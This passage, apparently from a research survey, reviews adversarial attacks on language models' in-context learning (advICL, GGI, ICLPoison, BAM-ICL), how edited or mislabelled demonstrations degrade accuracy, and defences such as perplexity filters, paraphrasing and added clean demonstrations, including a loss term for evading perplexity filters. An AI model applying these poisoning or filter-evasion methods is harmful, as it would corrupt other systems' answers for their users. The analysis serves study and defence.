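On their arithmetic task, Jiao and colleagues measured how much attention each head paid to each demonstration and how much the head's output changed when they corrupted that demonstration. The two were only weakly related, so corrupting a demonstration doesn't necessarily disturb the heads that attend strongly to it. This is a reason for caution about attention maps in general.

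They then switched off the heads that scored highest on both measures combined. Switching off eight of these heads raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on corrupted prompts by 11% in relative terms, while switching off eight random heads lowered it by 2%. These heads therefore cause some of the errors. For Qwen3-4B, however, the gain never exceeded 2%, no matter which heads or how many they switched off, so the harm in that model must come mostly from other mechanisms.

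An attention map shows where a head reads from, but not which answer the head supports. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some heads which respond to the demonstrated task push the model away from the correct answer. One group of heads opposed the correct answer on one task but supported it on another, where the model had to supply antonyms.

### Correct demonstrations can mislead too

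In May 2026, Qiu and colleagues separated the effect of unusual demonstrations from that of wrong ones. They put 32 film-review demonstrations in a prompt and replaced some with edited versions. When an edit reversed the sentiment, for example by changing "can say" to "can't say", they updated the label so that every demonstration stayed correct.

The researchers took human-written edits from an existing benchmark and randomly chose which demonstrations to replace, repeating the random choice 100 times. As a control, they replaced sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east." The attackers, by contrast, keep the old labels and search for damaging edits.

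The table shows accuracy on ordinary reviews, in per cent:

| | All clean | Half edited | All edited | All neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B** | 100.0 | 95.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| **Llama-2-70B** | 100.0 | 99.5 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 98.9 | 96.6 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| **Llama-3.1-70B** | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| **Gemma-4 2B** | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| **Gemma-4 31B** | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
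| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

(The paper's text describes these falls as 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B and 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. According to its own detailed table, 96.4% and 98.2% are the scores *without any demonstrations*, and the scores with 32 clean ones are those given here.)

With thirty-two correct examples, Llama-2-7B performed close to chance on a task it could do almost perfectly with no examples. Neutral facts usually lowered scores far less than edited reviews did. With three-quarters of the demonstrations replaced, Llama-2-7B scored 80.3% with edited reviews and 99.1% with facts. One exception was Llama-2-13B, whose score fell slightly more with a full set of facts than with a full set of edited reviews.

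Every sentence in the prompt came with an instruction to do sentiment analysis and answer "positive" or "negative", so Llama-2-7B is very unlikely to have misidentified the task. If it inferred something wrong from its context, the error must have been about something narrower, such as which words in a review to base its answer on.

Another test supports this. Qiu and colleagues put the same prompts in front of *edited* reviews:

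| | Edited reviews, no demonstrations | Edited reviews, clean demonstrations | Edited reviews, edited demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B** | 93.6 | 48.0 | 88.7 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 93.6 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
| **Qwen2.5-32B** | 79.1 | 37.3 | 99.2 |
| **Qwen3.5-2B** | 58.2 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| **Gemma-4 31B** | 97.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

Without demonstrations, Llama-2-7B handled the edited sentences well. Clean demonstrations harmed its answers on edited reviews about as much as edited demonstrations harmed its answers on ordinary ones. The clean examples may have taught it to rely on positive or negative words, which works unless a sentence contains "can't say", and the edited examples may have taught it to reverse the meaning of those words. This is a guess, but Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may learn from the negated examples to flip the sentiment, and then do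 so where nothing is negated.

Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy on edited reviews should have risen when the demonstrations matched them, but it fell to 15.8%. The experiment allowed only the two labels as answers, so the model gave the opposite label most of the time. Gemma-4 2B's accuracy also fell, from 46.1% to 28.8%.

### Contextual evidence shift

Qiu and colleagues call their explanation contextual evidence shift. It is a version of the Bayesian account in which the model infers more than the task. It also infers what sort of inputs to expect, which features matter and what to ignore. If a share ρ of the demonstrations is edited, the model sees a mixture:

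```
evidence = (1 − ρ) · ordinary examples + ρ · edited examples
```

With more edited examples in the mixture, the model adapts more to edited inputs and does worse on ordinary ones.

Models may not give every demonstration equal weight, so the paper replaces ρ with an effective share m, the total weight of the edited demonstrations:

```
m = sum of wᵢ over the edited demonstrations,   where w₁ + … + w_N = 1
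```

Suppose four demonstrations have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Editing the last one makes m, the edited share of the total weight, 40%, while editing the first makes it 10%. In both cases ρ is 25%, because one of the four demonstrations has been edited.

Nobody has measured the weights. If edits in one place do more harm, one can always say that the model gave that place more weight, so the formula describes such results without predicting them. The researchers call the formula an "explanatory abstraction". It would become testable if someone estimated the weights from one set of edits and used them to predict the effect of another.

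The theory seems most useful for attacks whose altered text resembles the original. Qiu and colleagues also paired the edited sentences with plainer originals, such as "this film is wonderful", so that the two looked less alike. At low values of ρ, the edits then did less harm. Perhaps an odd example influences a model more when it looks like all the others. If so, the similarity limits in attacks like advICL, which are meant to fool people, might also make the attacks work better on the model. But advICL's typos wouldn't obviously lead a model to predict anything except more typos, and the query contains none.

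### Smaller effects on logic problems

The film-review edits change what a demonstration means, even though its label stays correct. Two other tests avoid this. In ProverQA, a set of logic puzzles, the researchers added distracting facts to the demonstrations and shuffled the premises, but left the answers and worked reasoning unchanged. With all eight demonstrations altered, accuracy on the hardest puzzles fell from 57.8% to 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 74.5% to 67.6% for Qwen2.5-14B. Gemma-4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B lost about one point or less, and on the easiest puzzles no model lost a full point.

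Even the altered demonstrations were usually better than none. Without demonstrations, Qwen2.5-14B scored only 56.5% on the hardest puzzles. The damage may have been so limited because the worked reasoning shows the model how to reach the answer while ignoring the distractions.

Results on maths problems were less consistent. The researchers added irrelevant numbers to all 16 demonstrations, again without changing any answers. On complex problems, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the accuracy of the 13B and 70B versions did not fall. So for at least one small model, altered demonstrations with correct answers can greatly reduce accuracy, even when the edits don't reverse any meaning and nobody has searched for the most harmful ones.

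### Why larger models might resist

Within most of these model families, the largest version lost the least accuracy, but size doesn't fully explain the losses. On film reviews, Llama-2-13B lost 3 points and Llama-2-70B lost 12. Clean accuracy is also so close to 100% that a large model's answers could become much less certain before any of them changed. The test set is small, too. The scores without demonstrations are all consistent with 110 reviews, which would make each review worth 0.9 points.

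Proofs about simplified transformers suggest one way that depth could help a model resist misleading examples. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* treats each layer as one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. A well-trained deeper model takes more and smaller steps, and the proven limit on its error under misleading examples is lower. If one ignores the unknown constants, that benefit levels off after a few layers. In the paper's illustration, GPT-2 small (12 layers) named basketball as Nadal's best sport after two copies of the true sentence "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball", while GPT-2 large (36 layers) needed 11 copies. Those models differ in width as well as depth, and the proof doesn't cover text or edits found by search.

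### Does it matter where the edits are?

If demonstrations carry unequal weight, edits in some places should do more harm than in others, which is also the premise of BAM-ICL's learned budgets. Qiu and colleagues tested this on film reviews by editing a block of demonstrations at the start, in the middle or at the end of the prompt. These are the accuracies with 24 of 32 demonstrations edited:

| | Random places | First 24 | Middle 24 | Last 24 |
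|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B** | 88.2 | 81.1 | 74.8 | 77.6 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 94.9 | 83.4 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | 95.0 | 89.8 | 93.5 | 95.4 |

Edits at the start hurt two of the three models most, and edits next to the query did them no more harm than edits in random places. For Llama-2-7B, edits in the middle did more harm here than edits near the query. The paper's conclusion that smaller models are especially sensitive to edits near the query is therefore only partly true of Llama-2-7B, and the other two models show the opposite pattern.

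Some of these differences may be noise. The main experiment also edited 24 demonstrations at random, and Llama-2-7B scored 80.3% there, almost eight points lower than in this table.

The attention maps also differ. Qiu and colleagues' maps show models attending mostly to the demonstrations nearest the query, with larger models shifting more attention back to the clean ones at the start. Zhou and colleagues' maps show LLaMA-7B attending mostly to the front of the prompt. They use this to explain why clean demonstrations helped LLaMA-7B when placed before the altered ones but hardly at all when placed after. On SST-2, the published success rate of their attack fell from 100% to 49.1% with the clean demonstrations before the altered ones, and to 98.3% with them after. About 50% means no effect on this measure, so the clean demonstrations in front may have cancelled the attack completely.

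Another explanation doesn't depend on which text the model attends to. These models pass information only from left to right, so text after the altered demonstrations can't change the vectors the model computes for them, and the suffixes keep the internal effect the attacker tuned them for. Text before the altered demonstrations changes all those vectors. Order didn't matter for OPT-6.7B, whose rate fell to about 50% whether the clean demonstrations came before or after the altered ones.

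Jiao and colleagues also found that the same corrupted example did more damage in some positions than in others. Switching off the attention heads they had identified made the damage somewhat more even across positions. Position clearly matters for many models, but there is no general rule that attackers or other people ordering a prompt could rely on.

### How many answers would flip anyway?

Some of the answer changes that these attacks cause might also happen without an attacker. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured how often irrelevant text changes a model's answers. They put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions, using ten different texts, and sampled each model 20 times per question with the text and 20 times without. Because sampled answers vary anyway, they estimated how much change chance alone would produce and subtracted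 it.

Overall accuracy hardly moved for most models, but this hid changes in both directions. The researchers' measure of instability is the average size of the change in accuracy on a question, whether up or down. It gives a rough base rate for the attacks. If the average change is gains minus losses, and the instability is gains plus losses, then

```
losses = (instability − average change) / 2
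```

For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, that is (4.6 + 2.1) / 2, or about 3.4 points. Divided by its accuracy of 81.2%, this means that the made-up words cost it about 4% of its correct answers. Here is the same calculation for four models, all in per cent and without extended reasoning:

| | Accuracy without the text | Average change | Instability | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
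| **GPT-5.5** | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | about 1 |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro** | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | about 3 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | about 4 |
| **Mistral-Large-3** | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | about 8 |

The values in the last column are probably a little low because they average over ten texts, so helpful and harmful effects on the same question partly cancel out. The models are steadier, though, when they reason first. When GPT-4.1 wrote out its reasoning, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3% to 1.3%.

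Even ten tokens of irrelevant text had a measurable effect, and meaningful text could also be disruptive. Of the four kinds of irrelevant text that the researchers tried on GPT-5.4, the most disruptive on average was a series of 20 other questions from the same benchmark with the model's answers. This was also the kind most like a set of demonstrations.

The attacks achieve flip rates well above a base rate of a few per cent. With eight demonstrations, advICL flipped 56% to 100% of LLaMA-7B's correct answers, and even in Yu and colleagues' less favourable setup it flipped 14% to 34% on the three tasks compared earlier. The comparison is loose because these were small 2023 models doing classification, and small models may be more fragile. But Llama-2-7B's score fell by less than one point when Qiu and colleagues replaced half the demonstrations with neutral facts, which suggests that a single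 untargeted change does little to such models too.

advICL's many attempts per query could raise the base rate, though. How far depends on whether each attempt endangers a fresh set of answers or the same few every time. Zhang and colleagues' results point towards the same few. On MMLU-Pro, the tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most accounted for 88% of all the change. The affected questions also overlapped between different kinds of text, but only partly. Very short and very long texts had largely different victims.

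So luck over many attempts could explain a good part of the lower success rates, such as the 14% that Yu and colleagues found on RTE. It is less likely to explain rates near 100%, which would require almost every answer to be fragile. Whether an answer is fragile seems to depend mostly on the model. Changes on the same question were uncorrelated between models, and ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than clear ones. Questions on which a model was already unsure tended to change more, but its uncertainty didn't predict whether the change would help or hurt. Irrelevant text pushes such answers either way, while an attacker who can see the label scores keeps only the edits that push them towards a mistake.

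## Can the edits be noticed or removed?

An attacker who poisons a shared prompt needs the altered demonstrations to stay in it, so the edits have to get past anyone who reads the prompt and any software that checks it. The GGI and ICLPoison papers call their edits imperceptible, and the BAM-ICL paper calls its own stealthy. But the papers disagree about which edits stand out, and only the advICL paper reports asking people.

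### What the human raters judged

Wang and colleagues gave annotators successful advICL attacks on LLaMA-7B, apparently 100 for each dataset and number of demonstrations. The annotators judged whether the altered demonstrations were coherent, grammatical and fluent, and between 88% and 96% of the examples met all three criteria.

Raters may have noticed the edits even in examples that passed this test. Three of advICL's four kinds of edit are misspellings, yet about nine in ten examples counted as grammatical, so the raters probably tolerated typos they could see. There are also no ratings of the original demonstrations, some of which might have failed before they were edited because SST-2 is full of sentence fragments. If all the originals would have passed, the edits made about one in ten fail, but if only 90% would have passed, the edits didn't lower the pass rate.

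A stricter test would mix altered and unaltered demonstrations and ask people to pick out the altered ones.

### Perplexity

Software usually looks for odd text by measuring perplexity. A language model reads the text and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of T tokens,

```
perplexity = exp( −[ log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(w_T | w₁ … w_T₋₁) ] / T )
```

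A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Misspellings and stray words are hard to predict, so they raise perplexity.

With eight demonstrations, advICL raised the average perplexity of the prompt from 6.1 to 6.8 on RTE, from 5.6 to 7.2 on DBpedia, from 7.0 to 8.8 on TREC and from 10.2 to 16.5 on SST-2. But with a single SST-2 demonstration, perplexity fell from 46.8 to 36.7. Misspelling words shouldn't make a text more predictable, so the drop may be due to a few very strange texts, which can dominate an average of perplexities.

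The "perplexity" that He et al. also report is actually its logarithm, which makes the differences look smaller than they are. For SST-2 texts edited and apparently scored with LLaMA-2-7B, the figure is 5.48 for the originals, 6.66 with synonyms, 7.45 with changed characters and 7.75 with suffixes. In ordinary perplexity, synonyms multiply the original value by about 3, character changes by about 7 and suffixes by about 10.

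### Do suffixes stand out?

Zhou and colleagues argue that a grammar check easily catches character edits, while GGI's suffixes are "not easily identified as typos or gibberish". But Chu and colleagues call those suffixes easy to detect. According to He and colleagues, suffixes are generally the most conspicuous of their three kinds of edit and synonyms the least.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the teams scored different edits in different texts:

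| | Edits | Text scored |
|---|---|---|
| **Zhou and colleagues** | Suffixes of one or two tokens | Whole prompts with four demonstrations |
| **He and colleagues** | Five tokens, characters or words | Single demonstrations |
| **Chu and colleagues** | Up to three swapped words, compared with GGI's suffixes | Single demonstrations |

Both differences favour GGI's suffixes in the test by Zhou and colleagues. Suppose a demonstration has 20 tokens with an average negative log probability of 5, and each suffix token has one of 12. Suppose also that the whole prompt has 160 tokens with an average of 3, because the template and labels are easy to predict. With these invented numbers, perplexity changes as follows:

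| Text scored | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration, five-token suffix | 148 | 602 |
| One demonstration, one-token suffix | 148 | 207 |
| Whole prompt, one-token suffix on each of four demonstrations | 20 | 25 |

The same kind of token quadruples the perplexity in the first row and raises it by a quarter in the last. GGI's suffixes are often ordinary words, while ICLPoison's include strings like "ausemployedBlamkAut".

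The figures from He and colleagues only partly support their ranking. Suffixes scored highest on four of five tasks with LLaMA-2-7B, but across all six open models they scored highest in 15 of 30 cases, and character edits did in the other 15. Synonyms scored lowest in 28 of the 30. The two teams therefore agree that character edits are conspicuous but disagree about suffixes.

A test by Zhou and colleagues counts against their claim of stealth. They tried Onion, a filter that deletes a word if the rest of the text becomes much more fluent without it. On Vicuna-7B, it recovered 73% to 78% of the accuracy that GGI had removed. A suffix hardly changes the perplexity of a long prompt, but a filter that tests one word at a time can still find it.

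BAM-ICL's word swaps looked more natural on average. In one test, the altered demonstrations had a perplexity of 13.8 with one edited token and 16.3 with three. Reducing the perturbation budget only lowered the latter to 16.1, so the number of edited tokens mattered more than how far each one moved in the embedding space. Chu and colleagues also compared individual outputs with GGI's, but reported only that "more than half" of BAM-ICL's had the lower perplexity.

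### How many would a filter catch?

Averages don't show how many altered demonstrations a filter would catch, because clean texts vary too. He and colleagues give a spread for each average. They call it a standard error, but it is so large that it looks more like a standard deviation. If it is, and the scores are roughly normally distributed, one can estimate what a simple cutoff would do. Here the cutoff lies halfway between the averages for clean texts and texts with suffixes, using the scores for LLaMA-2-7B:

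| Share of texts flagged | Clean | Synonym | Character | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CoLA** | 1% | 3% | 61% | 99% |
| **SST-2** | 16% | 52% | 88% | 84% |

On CoLA, the filter would catch nearly every suffix and miss nearly every synonym edit. On SST-2, it would also discard about one clean review in six. Someone choosing eight demonstrations from thousands can discard that many and still have enough, but the same rate would be a serious problem if the filter were rejecting users' queries.

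### Does the label still fit?

A fluent edit can also be noticed if it makes the demonstration's label wrong. BAM-ICL turns praise into criticism in some film reviews, and it makes similar changes in OLID, a collection of tweets labeled as offensive or not. It changes "You are such an idiot for thinking that way!" to "You are such an genius for celebrating that victory!" but keeps the label "offensive". Another edited tweet calls it a horrible day to destroy others and spread chaos but keeps the label "not-offensive". A perplexity filter might miss these edits, but a person who compared the text with its label would see the problem.

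In the printed AG's News attack, by contrast, all four labels remain defensible, although the headlines are now false or absurd. "Oil prices soar to all-time record" becomes "Solar prices plunge to all-time low" and keeps the label Business, and a headline about football becomes one about cricket and keeps the label Sports. The model still changes its answer on a story about the US central bank from Business to World. So BAM-ICL can succeed without mislabelling its demonstrations, though one example doesn't show how often it does.

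Even an edit that preserves a sentence's meaning can make its label wrong if the task is about wording. The task in CoLA is to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English. If an attacker adds "Anti Africa OH Min==" to an acceptable sentence, or puts stray punctuation inside its words, the sentence is no longer acceptable but is still labeled as acceptable. ICLPoison's results on CoLA therefore mix the effects of odd text and wrong labels.

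advICL's similarity limit cannot rule out wrong labels. A cosine of at least 0.8 guarantees that the sentence encoder's vectors for the old and new text are at most 37 degrees apart. This excludes replacing a demonstration with text that the encoder considers unrelated. It sets no limit on how many words may change, and it gives no special protection to the one word that decides the label. Two altered versions of a demonstration can both pass while having a similarity of only 0.28 to each other, if they differ from the original in opposite directions.

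The average similarities of 0.94 to 0.99 that Wang and colleagues report are also less reassuring than they look, because they are measured over whole prompts, including text that the attacker wasn't allowed to change. Chu and colleagues likewise take high cosine similarity as a sign that BAM-ICL preserves meaning, but the film reviews printed in their paper contradict this.

The advICL raters didn't check labels. To test these directly, researchers could ask people to label the altered demonstrations without seeing the original labels, then count how often their answers differ from the originals.

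### Rewriting the demonstrations

A defender doesn't have to find the edits to remove them. He and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the text, which should keep the meaning and drop whatever doesn't belong. These are LLaMA-2-7B's accuracies before and after paraphrasing, in per cent:

| | Clean | Random labels | Synonym | Character | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SST-2** | 88.6 → 83.1 | 82.1 → 85.4 | 18.5 → 52.1 | 26.8 → 60.2 | 20.4 → 80.2 |
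| **CoLA** | 63.8 → 65.2 | 55.5 → 53.9 | 15.3 → 36.5 | 22.7 → 50.6 | 13.6 → 58.5 |
| **Poem** | 62.9 → 63.7 | 51.4 → 52.1 | 18.1 → 34.3 | 23.3 → 43.7 | 17.2 → 55.2 |
| **Emo** | 73.1 → 75.5 | 43.6 → 48.2 | 14.9 → 40.7 | 17.5 → 48.3 | 12.7 → 66.8 |
| **AG's News** | 73.2 → 70.6 | 57.0 → 55.7 | 13.6 → 38.2 | 19.4 → 47.2 | 11.9 → 64.3 |

Paraphrasing removed most of the damage from suffixes. After paraphrasing, average accuracy was 7 points below the score with paraphrased clean text for suffixes, 22 points below for character edits and 31 points below for synonyms. GPT-4 can recognise a string of unrelated tokens as junk, but if a synonym edit has changed "crude oil" to "coarse oil", a faithful paraphrase will probably keep the changed meaning.

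The result for character edits is more surprising, since GPT-4 can usually read misspelled text. Perhaps it sometimes guessed the wrong word. Some of the edits are severe, such as one that changed "offers a hope" to "offers c hopqY".

Wrong labels alone don't easily explain why the synonym edits remained so effective after paraphrasing. On all five tasks, the model was less accurate with the paraphrased synonym edits than with completely random labels. For that to happen, the swaps would have to make labels wrong in a consistent direction, as reversing the sentiment of reviews would, or the new wording would have to do some other harm that paraphrasing preserves. Reversal is harder to imagine for news topics, where accuracy was 38.2% with the synonym edits and 55.7% with random labels.

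Paraphrasing also has drawbacks. It lowered accuracy with clean SST-2 demonstrations by 5.5 points, and on CoLA it could correct the mistakes that a demonstration is supposed to show. It also uses a much stronger model than the one it protects. A defender with access to GPT-4 could have it classify the reviews directly, and GPT-4 was 95.1% accurate on clean SST-2 prompts. Paraphrasing makes more sense for a prompt that serves many queries, because the defender has to rewrite the demonstrations only once.

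### Adding clean demonstrations

Zhou and colleagues' defence leaves the altered demonstrations in place and adds an equal number of clean ones, drawn at random from the training data. The defender needs no access to the model's internals and doesn't have to know which demonstrations are bad. One way to measure the benefit is the share of lost accuracy that comes back:

```
recovery = (accuracy with defence − accuracy under attack) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack)
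```

When the clean demonstrations came first, this share ranged from 40% to 86% against GGI. The attack had cut LLaMA3.1-8b's accuracy on SST-2 from 89% to 50% with eight demonstrations. After a drop of that size, recovering 40% to 86% of the loss would bring accuracy back to between 66% and 84%. Placing the clean demonstrations last gave erratic results, as in the earlier tests.

A defender who has enough demonstrations that they know to be clean could use only those, which would remove the attack completely. Adding demonstrations to the suspect ones makes sense mainly when the defender can't delete those, for example because a service provider inserts them, or when the added ones come from a source that is probably, but not certainly, clean.

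Chu and colleagues put clean demonstrations in front of BAM-ICL's altered ones on SST-2. Its ASR fell by much less than GGI's, especially in longer prompts. They also tried defences that filter or detect suspicious demonstrations:

| Fall in ASR | BAM-ICL | GGI |
|---|---|---|
| **Demonstrations checked individually** | 19.63 | 39.83 |
| **Several checked together** | 19.66 | 22.32 |

GGI lost far more when the defence examined each demonstration separately, which is consistent with a short suffix being harder to detect in a long prompt. But the two checks may have used different methods, so this evidence is only suggestive.

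A weaker attack starts with a lower success rate, so a smaller fall doesn't necessarily mean that more of the attack survives. In the main experiments, BAM-ICL's success rate on SST-2 was between 37% and 53%, so a fall of about 20 points would remove a large part of it. The success rates under each defence would be more informative than the falls.

BAM-ICL may still work when clean demonstrations are added partly because it sometimes creates wrong ones. If clean examples come before a review that praises a film but is labeled "negative", the model sees contradictory evidence about the task, and the mislabeled review is closer to the query.

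None of the attackers in these tests could adapt to the defence. Besides tuning their edits with clean demonstrations in the prompt, they could paraphrase each candidate themselves and keep the edits that still work. To evade a perplexity filter, they could add a penalty to the loss L that their search already minimises:

```
minimise   L(δ) + λ · log perplexity(x + δ)
```

A larger λ gives more natural edits but leaves fewer to choose from, so the attack would probably lose some strength. Defenders need to know how much, but the published recovery figures don't include a test of this.
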